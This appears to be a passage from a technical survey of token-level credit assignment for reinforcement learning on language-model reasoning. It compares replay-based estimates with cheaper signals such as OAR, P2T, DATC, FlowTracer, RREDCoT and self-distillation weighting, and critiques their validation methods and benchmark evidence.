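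In a trace of 10,000 tokens, the value after one token is also the value before the next, so one set of continuations per position is enough. If each continuation is on average half as long as the trace, running 190 at every position to find effects of 0.10 takes about 9.5 billion tokens. Finding effects of 0.01 would take 100 times as many. The mean credit in the earlier example of a trace this long was only 0.00006.

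Testing so many tokens also produces false discoveries. Suppose the success rate stays near 50% and no token in the trace has any effect. With 190 continuations at each position, about 500 of the 10,000 differences would still pass a 95% test, and the largest would be about 0.2. A researcher looking for the most important token would therefore find one that appeared to have a large effect. The credits would still sum to the reward minus the starting value despite the noise, because errors at intermediate positions cancel.

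*Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for tokens after which the success rate drops sharply. It samples continuations at every position and flags a token if the drop passes a one-sided test at the 95% level. This is better than a fixed cut-off because the threshold rises where the estimates are noisier. But the test still flags up to about one in twenty tokens that have no effect, so flagged tokens are worth measuring again with fresh continuations.

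Binary search reduces the computation needed by comparing the success rates at the two ends of a stretch of text and searching within it only if they differ. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses this method to find "pivotal tokens", single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. According to the report, the search is guaranteed to find them all only if the success rate moves almost entirely in one direction. If a good idea raises the rate from 0.4 to 0.9 and a later slip returns it to 0.4, the rates at the two ends match and the search misses both changes.

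### Noise from the replay itself

Replay also depends on whether the software returns the model to the same state. While a model writes, the software stores the results of its attention computations for each token in a cache to avoid repeating them. Most replay studies feed the text back in as a new prompt instead of reusing the cache, so the software recomputes those results in bulk. The mathematics is the same, but the computer adds the numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. This changes the logits very slightly, which is occasionally enough to change a sampled token, and all the text after that token can then differ too.

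In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how much this affects credit estimates. He generated eight traces for each problem in a set from GSM8K and chose positions where the model's top two tokens had similar probabilities, with the first less than 2.7 times as likely as the second. At each position he sampled $K$ continuations after the token in the trace and $K$ after the best alternative. His credit estimate was the difference in success rates, which this report calls a contrast.

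He made each measurement three times, with the same random seeds:

- an exact pass, which resumed from the cache left by the original generation
- a second exact pass with identical requests, to supply a noise floor
- a re-feed pass, which cleared the cache and recomputed everything from the text

The main result is how often the estimate's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from the sign in the first exact pass, excluding positions where all three passes gave zero.

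| Model and setting | K | Re-feed pass differs | Second exact pass differs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, main run | 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always taking the likeliest token | 1 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 26.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, trained with GRPO | 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 26.3 |
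| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 27.8 |

Across six configurations and three models, re-feeding changed the estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the exact pass did. Part of this gap comes from the counting rule, which can include a position solely because the re-feed pass gave it a nonzero estimate. When Matteson counted only positions with a nonzero estimate in the first exact pass, the gap was 7 to 21 points.

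Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero value. Re-feeding reversed an estimate's sign in only 0.5% to 6.2% of cases, and the identical pass did so in up to 5.9%. The average shift was −0.011, with a 95% interval that includes zero, so conclusions that average over many tokens are probably safe.

Lists of important tokens are less reliable. Matteson selected every token with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, then measured the overlap between passes as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. In the main run, the overlap with the first pass was 0.68 for re-feeding and 0.84 for the identical pass. For Phi-4-mini, it was 0.34 and 0.63. With 16 continuations after each token, it reached 0.90 and 0.96, because a finer estimate is less likely to cross the threshold.

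He traced the effect to the order of the arithmetic by switching to batch-invariant kernels, routines that add numbers in the same order however the software groups requests. All three passes then agreed at all 395 positions. He ran this check on one model in one setting.

All three passes reuse the same random seeds, so their agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate. With fresh seeds, they would disagree much more. For example, if a token has no effect and the model succeeds half the time from that point, two independent measurements with $K = 4$ would differ in sign about 71% of the time, excluding pairs in which both are zero. Batch-invariant kernels make the noisy estimate reproducible, but reducing the noise requires more continuations.

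Exact resumption matters more for claims about a particular run, because testing them requires changing one token while keeping the later random draws fixed. If rounding alone can change the continuation, a different answer doesn't show that the token caused the change. The two exact passes disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates in the comparison, so a single rerun is weak evidence even when the software restores the cache.

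The experiments cover only grade-school problems, undecided positions, one inference engine and one type of processor. Matteson did not run a second re-feed pass, so it is unknown how much re-feed passes disagree with each other. He also develops a tool for saving a model's decoding state, which gives him an interest in the result, although he prefers the kernels, which others built, as a remedy. He published the code and records, and the runs cost less than $10 in total, so others could easily repeat them.

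### Sentences instead of tokens

Because replaying from every token takes so much computation, many researchers measure the effect of whole steps or sentences instead. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 continuations at each sentence of 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. The traces were one right and one wrong attempt at each of ten MATH problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, and they averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If a continuation is half as long as the trace on average, sampling at every sentence takes about 30 million tokens per trace, while sampling at every token would take nearly 900 million.

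A sentence is easier to interpret than half a word, and larger units tend to have larger effects. But a sentence's credit is the sum of its tokens' credits, so the credits for a good idea and a mistake in the same sentence can cancel. With 100 continuations in each set and a success rate of 50%, only differences above about 0.14 can be distinguished from sampling noise.

Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence's importance by the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers with and without it. The score is never negative, so it measures outcome influence rather than credit. One version compares continuations after the sentence with all continuations from just before it, including those in which the model writes much the same sentence again. Their preferred version, counterfactual importance, keeps only the continuations in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning.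 A sentence that the model nearly always writes scores low on the first version but can still score high on the second. The two values for the digit "7", 0.012 and 0.6, differ for the same reason.

They also tried interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once. Calculations had the largest effects by this measure, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work scored higher than calculations on counterfactual importance. The two measures can differ because a calculation changes what the model would answer immediately, but replacing it rarely changes the final answer if the plan already made that calculation inevitable.

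In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, for a total of 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. The success rate declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model pursues the answer of 20, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. Making the model answer immediately does not reveal this rise, because at sentence 13 the model still can't give the right answer without working through the conversion.

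The preferred score is unreliable when few replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten. Noise tends to push a KL divergence up when the true value is zero, so it should inflate the scores of calculations, which rarely get different replacements. Calculations still scored lower, so the noise doesn't explain the ranking. The pattern also appeared in a second model, with 8 billion parameters. Another method blocks all later attention to a sentence and records how the predictions change. Its results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). It measures direct effects between sentences, while resampling includes indirect ones.

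The sampling settings also affect what such experiments can detect. Bogdan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In the digit example, these settings remove "1", so the success rate is 60% both before and after "7", and "7" gets exactly zero credit. Replay under such settings measures credit for a distribution more concentrated on likely tokens than the full distribution used in training.

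### Jumps in success that people can and can't explain

Replay can give a reliable number that a reader still can't interpret. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the chance of a right answer through the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of six open models, mostly on competition mathematics. The paper calls this chance the "potential", which is the same quantity as the value, and estimates it from 128 continuations at each point.

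They prove that in correct traces the potential never falls on average from one token to the next, because selecting correct traces favours tokens that made success more likely. Individual traces are much less orderly. The researchers divided correct traces on AIME 2024 problems into 20 chunks. Only 15% to 45% of traces, depending on the model, had no chunk that lowered the potential by more than 10 percentage points. Some of these drops are noise, since a potential that stayed at 50% would show about one by chance. The count of large jumps is more robust, because each was at least 40 points, which is more than six standard errors. Between 36% and 62% of traces had a chunk that raised the potential by that much.

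Some of the jumps are easy to understand. In one problem, a condition on a set of whole numbers turns into a sum of powers of two that must equal 2,024. The potential of Qwen2.5-7B's trace rises when the model writes that the binary form of 2,024 determines the exponents. A person solving the problem would probably call this the key step.

The same trace has another sharp rise at the word "corresponding", just before the model lists the numbers in the set. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the word commits the model to writing down the values. When they looked at continuations without it, the model went on with unnecessary calculations and got wrong values. The rise therefore seems to be real and to depend on what the model would otherwise have written. A heat map of the trace would correctly highlight "corresponding", but readers couldn't tell from it why the word matters.

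Other values don't match what people find difficult. In a problem about walking speeds, a Qwen2.5 model sets up two equations and solves them for the first unknown, which raises the potential only slightly. Substituting that result to get the second unknown raises it more, though most people would find this step easier. The values are right for this model because it reliably solves the equations but often gets the substitution wrong. Anyone who expects a credit signal to highlight the hard mathematics would wrongly reject these values.

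Plausible reasoning can also receive no credit. In one trace from Qwen3-0.6B, the potential stays flat through almost the entire solution and rises only when the model gives the answer, 80, which doesn't follow from anything before it. The trace includes a statement that the answer is a guess. On AIME 2024, up to 20% of a model's correct traces had a potential below 5% until the very end, which the researchers take as a sign of guessing.

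In those traces, nearly all the credit goes to the tokens that state the guess. This is an accurate account of what produced the reward, because those tokens took the model from probable failure to success, but a developer might not want training to reinforce the guess. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* acknowledges a related risk in a procedure that builds a trace by sampling several candidate chunks and keeping the one with the highest potential. With enough candidates, the procedure could select a lucky guess, since no chunk has a higher potential than one that states the right answer.

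## Whether cheap signals agree with replay

Replaying every token of a long trace can take billions of generated tokens, far too many to generate for each trace in a training run. Several teams have therefore proposed token signals that need only one or a few extra passes over text the model has already written. Such a signal could substitute for replay if it matched replay on which tokens matter and in which direction.

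Signals from a pass over finished text may well disagree with replay, because the pass holds the later tokens fixed, while replay lets the model write them again. If a trace works out that 17 × 6 = 102 and the next sentence repeats "102", blanking out only the first copy may hardly affect the answer. But if the model had written "112" there and continued from it, that would probably have made the answer wrong.

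### How far the answer depends on a token

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, give more of a trace's advantage to the tokens on which the model's final answer depends. Their method, OAR, has two versions. The perturbation version, OAR-P, replaces one token with a padding token, leaves the rest of the trace as it was, and runs the model over the text again. The token's score is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the answer before and after:

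$$I_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $P$ is the predicted distribution with the original text and $P^{(t)}$ the one with token $t$ masked. This takes one pass per token.

Li and colleagues justify the score with Pinsker's inequality. Masking a token can't change the total probability of the answers the checker accepts by more than $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, so a score of 0.02 caps the change at 0.1. This bound is useful only for low scores. A high score may mean that probability moved from one wrong answer to another, or between two forms of the same answer, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Even a score of zero describes only the effect of masking the token in the finished text, so it doesn't rule out the case of the repeated "102".

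The gradient version, OAR-G, avoids the separate passes. It adds small random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the network's input, and measures how far the answer distribution moves. One backward pass gives the derivative $g_t$ of that movement with respect to each token's embedding $e_t$, and the score is

$$I_t = |g_t \cdot e_t|$$

The noise is necessary because the KL divergence has zero gradient when the two distributions match, which is where it reaches its minimum. If the answer is effectively a choice between two candidates and the noise is small, the noise multiplies every token's score by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking. With more candidates, a second draw of the noise could change the ranking.

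Neither score has a sign, so both measure influence on the outcome rather than credit. OAR takes the sign from the trace's reward. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, shrinks the weights of tokens below a threshold, enlarges the weights of those above it, and then adjusts all the weights to average 1. With a threshold of 0.4 and the boost used in the main experiments, scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 give weights of 0.25, 1 and 3 before the final adjustment.

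The trace's sign can be wrong for an individual token, and OAR's weights can magnify the error. If a sentence in a failed trace made the right answer much more likely, but the model later abandoned that answer, OAR would suppress the sentence more than almost anything else in the trace.

### The test with a swapped token

Li and colleagues checked the scores against a reference they call an oracle. They took correct traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and replaced a token with the model's second most likely choice. The model then finished the trace by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If the new answer was wrong, they labelled the original token causal. Unlike masking, this method lets the model regenerate everything after the change.

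They ranked the tokens in 500 traces by each signal and counted how many of the causal tokens fell in the top K%. A random ranking would put K% of them there on average. OAR-P put the most there at every cut-off, followed by OAR-G, with entropy well behind both. So a signal computed with the later text held fixed carries information about what happens when the model rewrites that text.

The oracle is a weak proxy for credit, though. Because it starts only from correct traces, it can find tokens whose replacement breaks a solution, but not tokens that hurt one. It also tests only one alternative, which might be a synonym. And it runs only one continuation, so it gives no success rate and replay noise can affect each label.

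A more serious problem is that the test, as described, has no control in which the model keeps the original token and then decodes greedily. Suppose a sampled trace succeeded only because the model picked an unlikely but correct token at position 300, where the greedy choice fails. Greedy decoding from position 50 may then fail whichever token is there. If replacing "So" with "Therefore" at position 50 leads to a wrong answer, the test labels "So" causal, even though keeping "So" would have led to the same failure. The test could mislabel many tokens before position 300 in this way.

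The comparison is also weaker evidence against entropy than it looks, because the oracle measures a contrast between two tokens instead of credit. In the earlier example, the oracle would mark the digit "7" as causal and entropy would miss it, but the credit of "7" is only 0.012. Entropy might agree better with a reference that measured credit.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of summarising the answer. Averaging the logits over the answer span gave the best recall, using the logits at the last position came second, and the drop in the log-probability of the model's answer came last. Only this last score has a sign, which separates tokens that support the answer from tokens that work against it. Accuracy after training followed the same order, at 78.4%, 78.0% and 77.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Three items would match a given order by chance one time in six, so this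 is weak evidence that better recall leads to better training.

### OAR in training

Li and colleagues trained three models with a group size of eight and at most 1,024 tokens per trace. The scores below are averages over maths benchmarks, and for the two larger models these averages combine accuracy on one attempt with success in 32 attempts.

| Model | GRPO | Random weights | Entropy | OAR-G | OAR-P |
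|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 49.7 |

The random-weight baseline gives each token a random weight between 0 and 1. It does about as well as plain GRPO, so uneven weights don't help by themselves. This is expected because random weights add noise to the update without changing its average direction. A stricter control would shuffle OAR's own weights among the tokens of each trace, which keeps the weights' spread and concentration and changes only which tokens get them.

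OAR-G beats entropy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, a much smaller margin than the recall test might suggest. The result also depends heavily on how the scores become weights. OAR-G on Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.1% on MATH500 with a threshold of 0.3 but 74.2% with a threshold of 0.7, below plain GRPO's 75.8%. Boosting without suppression made training unstable, and accuracy ended at 61.3%. Final accuracy therefore reflects the weighting rule as well as the signal, which makes it harder to infer the signal's validity from accuracy.

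OAR-G multiplied the time per token of the update by 1.4. OAR-P multiplied it by 4.2, even with the masked copies run in parallel.

### Signs from a learned reward model

OAR needs only the checker. Two other methods compute token scores by differentiating a learned reward model, so they don't rely on outcome rewards alone. The reward model adds information that a pass-or-fail result doesn't contain, as well as any errors it has learned.

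Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model. Their method, P2T, asks how much the model's grade for a reasoning step would change if a padding token replaced a given token. To avoid one pass per token, it uses a straight-line estimate:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

$R$ is the step's grade, $e_i$ is the token's embedding in the reward model, and $e_\varnothing$ is the padding token's embedding. A positive score means the token raised the grade.

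P2T then throws this sign away. It takes the size of each score as a share of the step's total and gives the token a reward of

$$R_s\,(1 + \eta\, w_i)$$

where $R_s$ is the step's grade, $w_i$ the token's share and $\eta$ is 0.5. If a step gets a bad grade, its most influential tokens get the largest penalty, including any that pushed the grade up. Wu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the sign, and it did worse, averaging 52.6% on seven maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared with 53.8% for the default. They suggest that the positive and negative terms in a step don't balance. Another possibility is that the straight-line estimate often gets the sign wrong.

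In the same experiment, plain GRPO scored 48.0%, and adding the step grades without dividing them among tokens raised the score to 50.6%. Dividing them added another 3.2 points. This gain is surprisingly large, because the formula changes the rewards very little. A token with a tenth of its step's influence gets only 5% more than a token with none. The result would be worth repeating with several random seeds.

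The choice of null token matters about as much. The score was 52.5% with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, 51.4% with a vector of zeros, and 50.3% with the end-of-turn marker, which is slightly below the score without any token-level division. Wu and colleagues attribute the last result to the marker signaling a finished response, so that inserting it changes what the reward model scores. P2T's scores, like contrasts measured by replay, depend on the alternative each token is compared with.

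These comparisons judge the scores by accuracy after training. A more direct check would be to replace the tokens of a few hundred steps one at a time, rerun the reward model and compare the actual changes in the grades with the estimates. This would take little compute and show how often the estimates have the right sign. It still wouldn't establish that the scores measure credit, because a step's grade is not the same as the chance of a correct final answer.

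Hu and colleagues keep the sign. Their method, DATC, is for preference training, where a reward model scores a whole response for helpfulness and there is no checker. It carries the gradient of that score back to the logits of the model in training, which gives a direction $g_t$ in which the score would rise. The token's score is the inner product of $g_t$ with the familiar push $k_t$ that makes the sampled token more likely:

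$$d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$$

If $d_t$ is positive, making the token more likely should raise the reward model's score.

This is closer to credit than any of the unsigned scores. Hu and colleagues show that $g_t$ has the form of the exact value gradient at the logits, with each candidate's credit replaced by a linear estimate from the reward model. With perfect estimates and only two candidates, $d_t$ would equal the sampled token's credit times $2p(1-p)$, up to a constant for the reward scale, where $p$ is the token's probability. In the running example, this gives 0.0005 for "7" and −0.023 for "1", which have the right signs, and zero for the filler word "So", even in a single trace.

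The factor $2p(1-p)$ shrinks scores at positions where the model is nearly certain. It is 0.5 for an even choice and 0.04 for the choice between "7" and "1", so DATC would give a decisive digit much less weight than an even choice with the same credit. The estimates themselves are a larger concern, because they come from running the reward model on the finished response with one embedding slightly altered and can't reflect how the model would have continued after a different token.

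DATC turns the scores into training weights between 0.25 and 4, so they never reverse the direction set by the response's advantage. A harmful token in a good response is still reinforced, at no less than a quarter of the usual strength.

The ablations for DATC are stronger than those for OAR. After a short round of supervised training, Qwen3-14B-Base won 37.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, when trained with GRPO and 49.6% when trained with DATC. Shuffling DATC's weights within each response lowered the win rate to 32.6%, so the gain depends on which tokens get the weight. Using only the lengths of the two vectors, not the angle between them, lowered it to 1.5%, so in this setting gradient size without direction did much worse than GRPO.

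Hu and colleagues also ran P2T here, and it scored 36.4%, no better than GRPO. This isn't a fair test of P2T as its designers use it, because the reward model grades whole responses instead of steps.

### Attention paths to the answer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowTracer, a method based on attention weights, which set how much each position draws from earlier ones. FlowTracer treats the trace as a network with links from earlier tokens to later ones, and uses the attention weights, averaged over the middle layers, as the links' capacities. It removes the branches that never reach the answer, then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and records how much passes through each token.

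For example, suppose token A sends 0.2 of its influence to token B and 0.6 to token C. B connects to the answer with a strength of 0.5, and C has no connection to it. A's connection to the answer then has a strength of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, all of it through B, so the method sends A's whole flow to B even though C has the larger attention weight.

The flow has no sign and doesn't depend on the reward, so a step that leads to a wrong answer can carry as much flow as one that leads to a right answer. Dong and colleagues treat attention as a map of which tokens pass information to which, and don't claim that it fully explains the model's reasoning.

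They tested the map on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B-Base by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and letting the model regenerate.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with the highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% with the lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The order is clear in both columns. But when an answer changes and its correctness doesn't, either both answers are wrong or they are the same answer in different forms. These cases make up about two thirds of the changes in the first row, so the middle column is mostly about outcome influence. The test also blocks a fifth of the trace at once, so it can't confirm the credit given to any single token.

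Another difficulty is that the high-flow tokens are mostly commas, line breaks and repeated symbols. Dong and colleagues interpret them as places where the model gathers information from the preceding text. Blocking so much punctuation might also simply make the text harder for the model to process. In training, boosting only the high-flow delimiters recovered most of the gain over GRPO, averaging 38.8% compared with 39.4% for the full method and 37.1% for GRPO. Even if these numbers are valid, a reader couldn't tell from a heat map of line breaks which idea mattered.

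FlowTracer multiplies the loss by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow. With Qwen3-8B-Base and traces of up to about 1,000 tokens, this raised the average on five maths benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%. Boosting the 40% with the lowest flow instead lowered it to 37.8%. Using the flow values directly as weights gave an average of 28.7% on the 4-billion-parameter model, well below GRPO. The flow values may therefore be useful for ranking tokens, but they don't measure how much credit each token should get.

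The same experiments include a baseline that boosts tokens with large gradients. Choosing tokens by gradient size alone gave no consistent benefit over GRPO. Across two models and two trace lengths, the baseline's average was higher than GRPO's in two cases and lower in two, with differences ranging from −0.8 to +1.5 points.

### Measuring progress against a known solution

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) assigns positive or negative credit without a learned reward model. It uses the reference answer and worked solution that come with many maths datasets. It divides a trace into segments and, after each one, computes the model's probability of giving the reference answer if it had to answer immediately, and its probability of producing the reference solution. A segment's credit is the sum of the changes in these two probabilities, so it can be negative.

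The first term resembles making the model answer immediately, which missed the decision to convert to decimal in the earlier binary-digits problem. The second term is meant to detect such steps, but it can do so only if they make the reference solution more likely. A sound step towards a different solution could make the reference less likely and get negative credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge this bias and argue that it should be rare in mathematics, which seems optimistic for problems with several standard methods.

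A solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the second term would be negligible when added to the change in the answer's probability. Taking logarithms solves this, as Ielanskyi and colleagues do in one experiment, but a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 then counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. If credit were defined as a change in expected reward, the rise from 0.1 to 1 would receive 100 times as much.

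The most direct of these comparisons with replay used four values for each segment: RREDCoT, a Monte Carlo estimate from sampled continuations, a leave-one-out score that deletes the segment, and the size of the gradient. The leave-one-out and gradient scores correlated highly with each other. RREDCoT was most similar to the Monte Carlo estimate. Their correlation was relatively high, and strongest late in the trace.

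Agreement is easier to get late in a trace, because the answer is nearly settled by then and the probability of answering correctly if the model answers immediately approaches the value. Noise in the sampled estimates also limits the correlation. If half the variance of the Monte Carlo values were noise, even a perfect signal would reach a correlation of only 0.71. More samples would reduce the noise, but the sampling already took 100 GPU-hours for 30 problems from AIME 2025, with up to 40 segments per trace.

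Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that attribution (what produced this text) is a different question from credit (what produced the reward), and that leave-one-out weights would be redundant in training because the gradient already emphasises the same segments. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with OAR, whose masking score is a kind of leave-one-out and did improve training. However, OAR's score is based only on the answer. The tests also differ, because OAR agreed with an unsigned record of which swaps break a correct trace, while the Monte Carlo estimate is a signed change in the success rate, and a signal could do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

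In training, RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and traces of up to 25,000 tokens. It scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 85.0% for GRPO, and 58.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.0% for GRPO. The GRPO run used an ordinary checker, while the RREDCoT run appears to have taken its reward from the probability of the reference answer, so the difference may not be due to credit alone. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO.

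### The signals side by side

The counterfactual references in the table below differ too much to rank all the signals against each other. "Swap test" means the oracle that Li and colleagues built from correct traces. An empty cell means the main experiments include no comparison with a counterfactual reference.

| Signal | Quantity measured | Source of sign | Reference used | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
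| OAR-P | Change in the answer distribution when a padding token replaces the token | Trace's reward | Swap test | Highest recall of the three signals compared |
| OAR-G | Sensitivity of the answer distribution to the token's embedding | Trace's reward | Swap test | Second-highest recall |
| Entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities | None of its own | Swap test | Lowest recall |
| P2T | Estimated change in a process reward model's grade when a padding token replaces the token | Step's grade; the raw score has a sign that training ignores | | |
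| DATC | Estimated change in a reward model's score if the token becomes more likely | Reward model for the score, response's advantage for the update | | |
| FlowTracer | Attention flow from question to answer through the token | Trace's reward | Blocking 20% of tokens together | Answer changed in 45.9% of cases for high flow, 29.5% for random and 14.9% for low |
| RREDCoT | Change in the probability of a reference answer and solution over a segment | Reference answer and solution | Monte Carlo continuations | Relatively high correlation, strongest late in the trace |

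## Whether better benchmark scores validate a credit signal

Comparisons with replay are scarce, so researchers usually defend a token signal with benchmark scores. They weight tokens by the signal during training and, if accuracy rises, conclude that the signal found the important tokens. But reweighting also changes the size and noise of each update, and often the length and variety of the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues raised scores without any token signal, just by changing which traces shared an update.

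### Masking spans of a solution

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) draw this conclusion and report more controls than most. Their method uses pattern matching to find up to ten spans in a trace, mainly calculations and sentences. It replaces each span with padding tokens and measures how much the log-probability of the trace's own answer drops. It then rescales these drops within the trace to get weights between 0.5 and 4.0, which multiply the tokens' terms in the loss.

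The experiments used three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K with DAPO using three random seeds. One control draws a random weight from the same range for each token. Another inverts the scores, so that the spans whose masking hurts the answer most get the lowest weights. The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training.

| Model | Masking weights | Uniform (DAPO) | Random | Inverted |
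|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.1 points amount to 10 to 14 of the 1,319 test problems. Only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at that point in training.

Khandoga and colleagues take the worse results from inverted weights as confirmation that their scores capture "genuine causal structure". These results do make it unlikely that just any uneven weighting of the same spans would have helped. For these models, training works better when it emphasises high-scoring spans than when it emphasises low-scoring ones, although on Qwen2.5-3B inverting the weights lowered performance by only 0.3 points, about one standard deviation.

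Inversion does not show which property of the spans is responsible, because it also reverses everything that correlates with the score. Longer spans score higher (the correlation has magnitude 0.56), and chained calculations are 11 times as common among critical spans as among low-scoring ones. Weights that favoured long spans or equations might therefore produce the same ordering. A training run with such weights would test this.

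The scores were also about 6% higher on average in wrong traces than in right ones. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that a span can be critical for producing a wrong answer. The method therefore measures how much a span influences the outcome, and a gain in accuracy doesn't show that this influence is credit.

The random control is weaker than it looks because independent random weights largely average out within a span, while the masking weights raise or lower the whole span together. The standard deviation is about 1 for a single random weight but only 0.23 for the mean weight of a 20-token span. Shuffling the masking weights among the spans would be a fairer comparison.

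### One trace, two verdicts

Some methods get a token-level signal by giving the model information about the outcome. In self-distillation, the model rescores its own trace with extra information in the prompt, such as the correct answer or test results, and the signal is the resulting change in each token's log-probability. When the extra information makes a token more likely, *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) gives that token more of the credit if the trace is correct and less of the blame if it is wrong.

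*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested whether such shifts depend on the outcome. It scored the tokens of 400 traces for 100 maths problems, using two opposed prompts for each trace. One prompt states that a verifier found the solution correct and extravagantly praises every step, while the other states that the solution was wrong and condemns every step.

If the model responded like a true hindsight probability, the two prompts would shift a token in opposite directions. With success and failure as the only outcomes, the ordinary probability is a weighted average of the two hindsight probabilities:

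$$\pi(o \mid s) = V\,h(o \mid s, 1) + (1-V)\,h(o \mid s, 0)$$

A token that is more likely given success must therefore be less likely given failure. But in the experiment, 8% to 10% of tokens shifted by more than 0.05 under both prompts, and 91% to 96% of these moved in the same direction.

He and colleagues also computed how much the changes caused by praise and condemnation overlap across the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Suppose praise raises a word's probability by 0.03 and condemnation raises it by 0.02. The changes differ by 0.01 and total 0.05, so the overlap is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. The overlap is zero when the changes go in opposite directions, as GRPO's do when the advantage changes sign. Across the 400 traces, the average overlap was 0.58 and the lowest was 0.49.

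The largest shifts were in interchangeable wording such as "So", "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while most digits and operators barely shifted. Three other pairs of prompts, including one with right and wrong reference solutions, led to the same conclusions. Extra text of this kind apparently changes how the model would phrase its reasoning, whatever the verdict. The part of the shift that differs between the two prompts could still carry information about the outcome.

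### Opposite weights that both help

CSCR, the training method that He and colleagues built on this finding, lowers a sensitive token's weight smoothly from 1 towards 0.8, based on the larger of the token's two shifts. It then rescales the weights in each trace to average 1. Fewer than 18% of the analysed tokens passed the threshold, so at that rate no weight would rise above about 1.04.

With this small change, average accuracy on five maths competitions rose from 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 71.2% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B, compared with GRPO. These gains are large for such mild weights, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

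The masking in *Beyond Uniform Credit* measures how much the answer depends on a span, whereas CSCR measures how much a token's probability depends on whether the model is given the outcome. The two methods therefore do not contradict each other, and both tend to move weight from connecting phrases to calculations.

In one of CSCR's ablations, He and colleagues raised the weights of the same sensitive tokens towards 1.2 instead of lowering them, and this also beat GRPO, though by less. This result is harder to reconcile with the usual inference, because the two gains would then show that the same tokens deserve both less credit and more.

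The algebra of the policy gradient makes this result less surprising. Multiplying the reward-weighted push on the logit of token $v$ by a weight $w$ that depends only on the preceding text also multiplies the average push, $p_v A_v$, by $w$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,R\,(\mathbb{1}[o=v]-p_v)\big] = w\,p_v A_v$$

A positive weight changes how fast the model learns at its position, but the average update there still favours the better tokens. This holds even if the weight has one positive value in correct traces and another in incorrect ones. It holds only approximately for CSCR's weights, which also depend on the sampled token, but those weights stay close to 1. Many weightings that contain no information about credit can therefore train a model well, and some will suit a particular model and learning rate better than uniform weights do.

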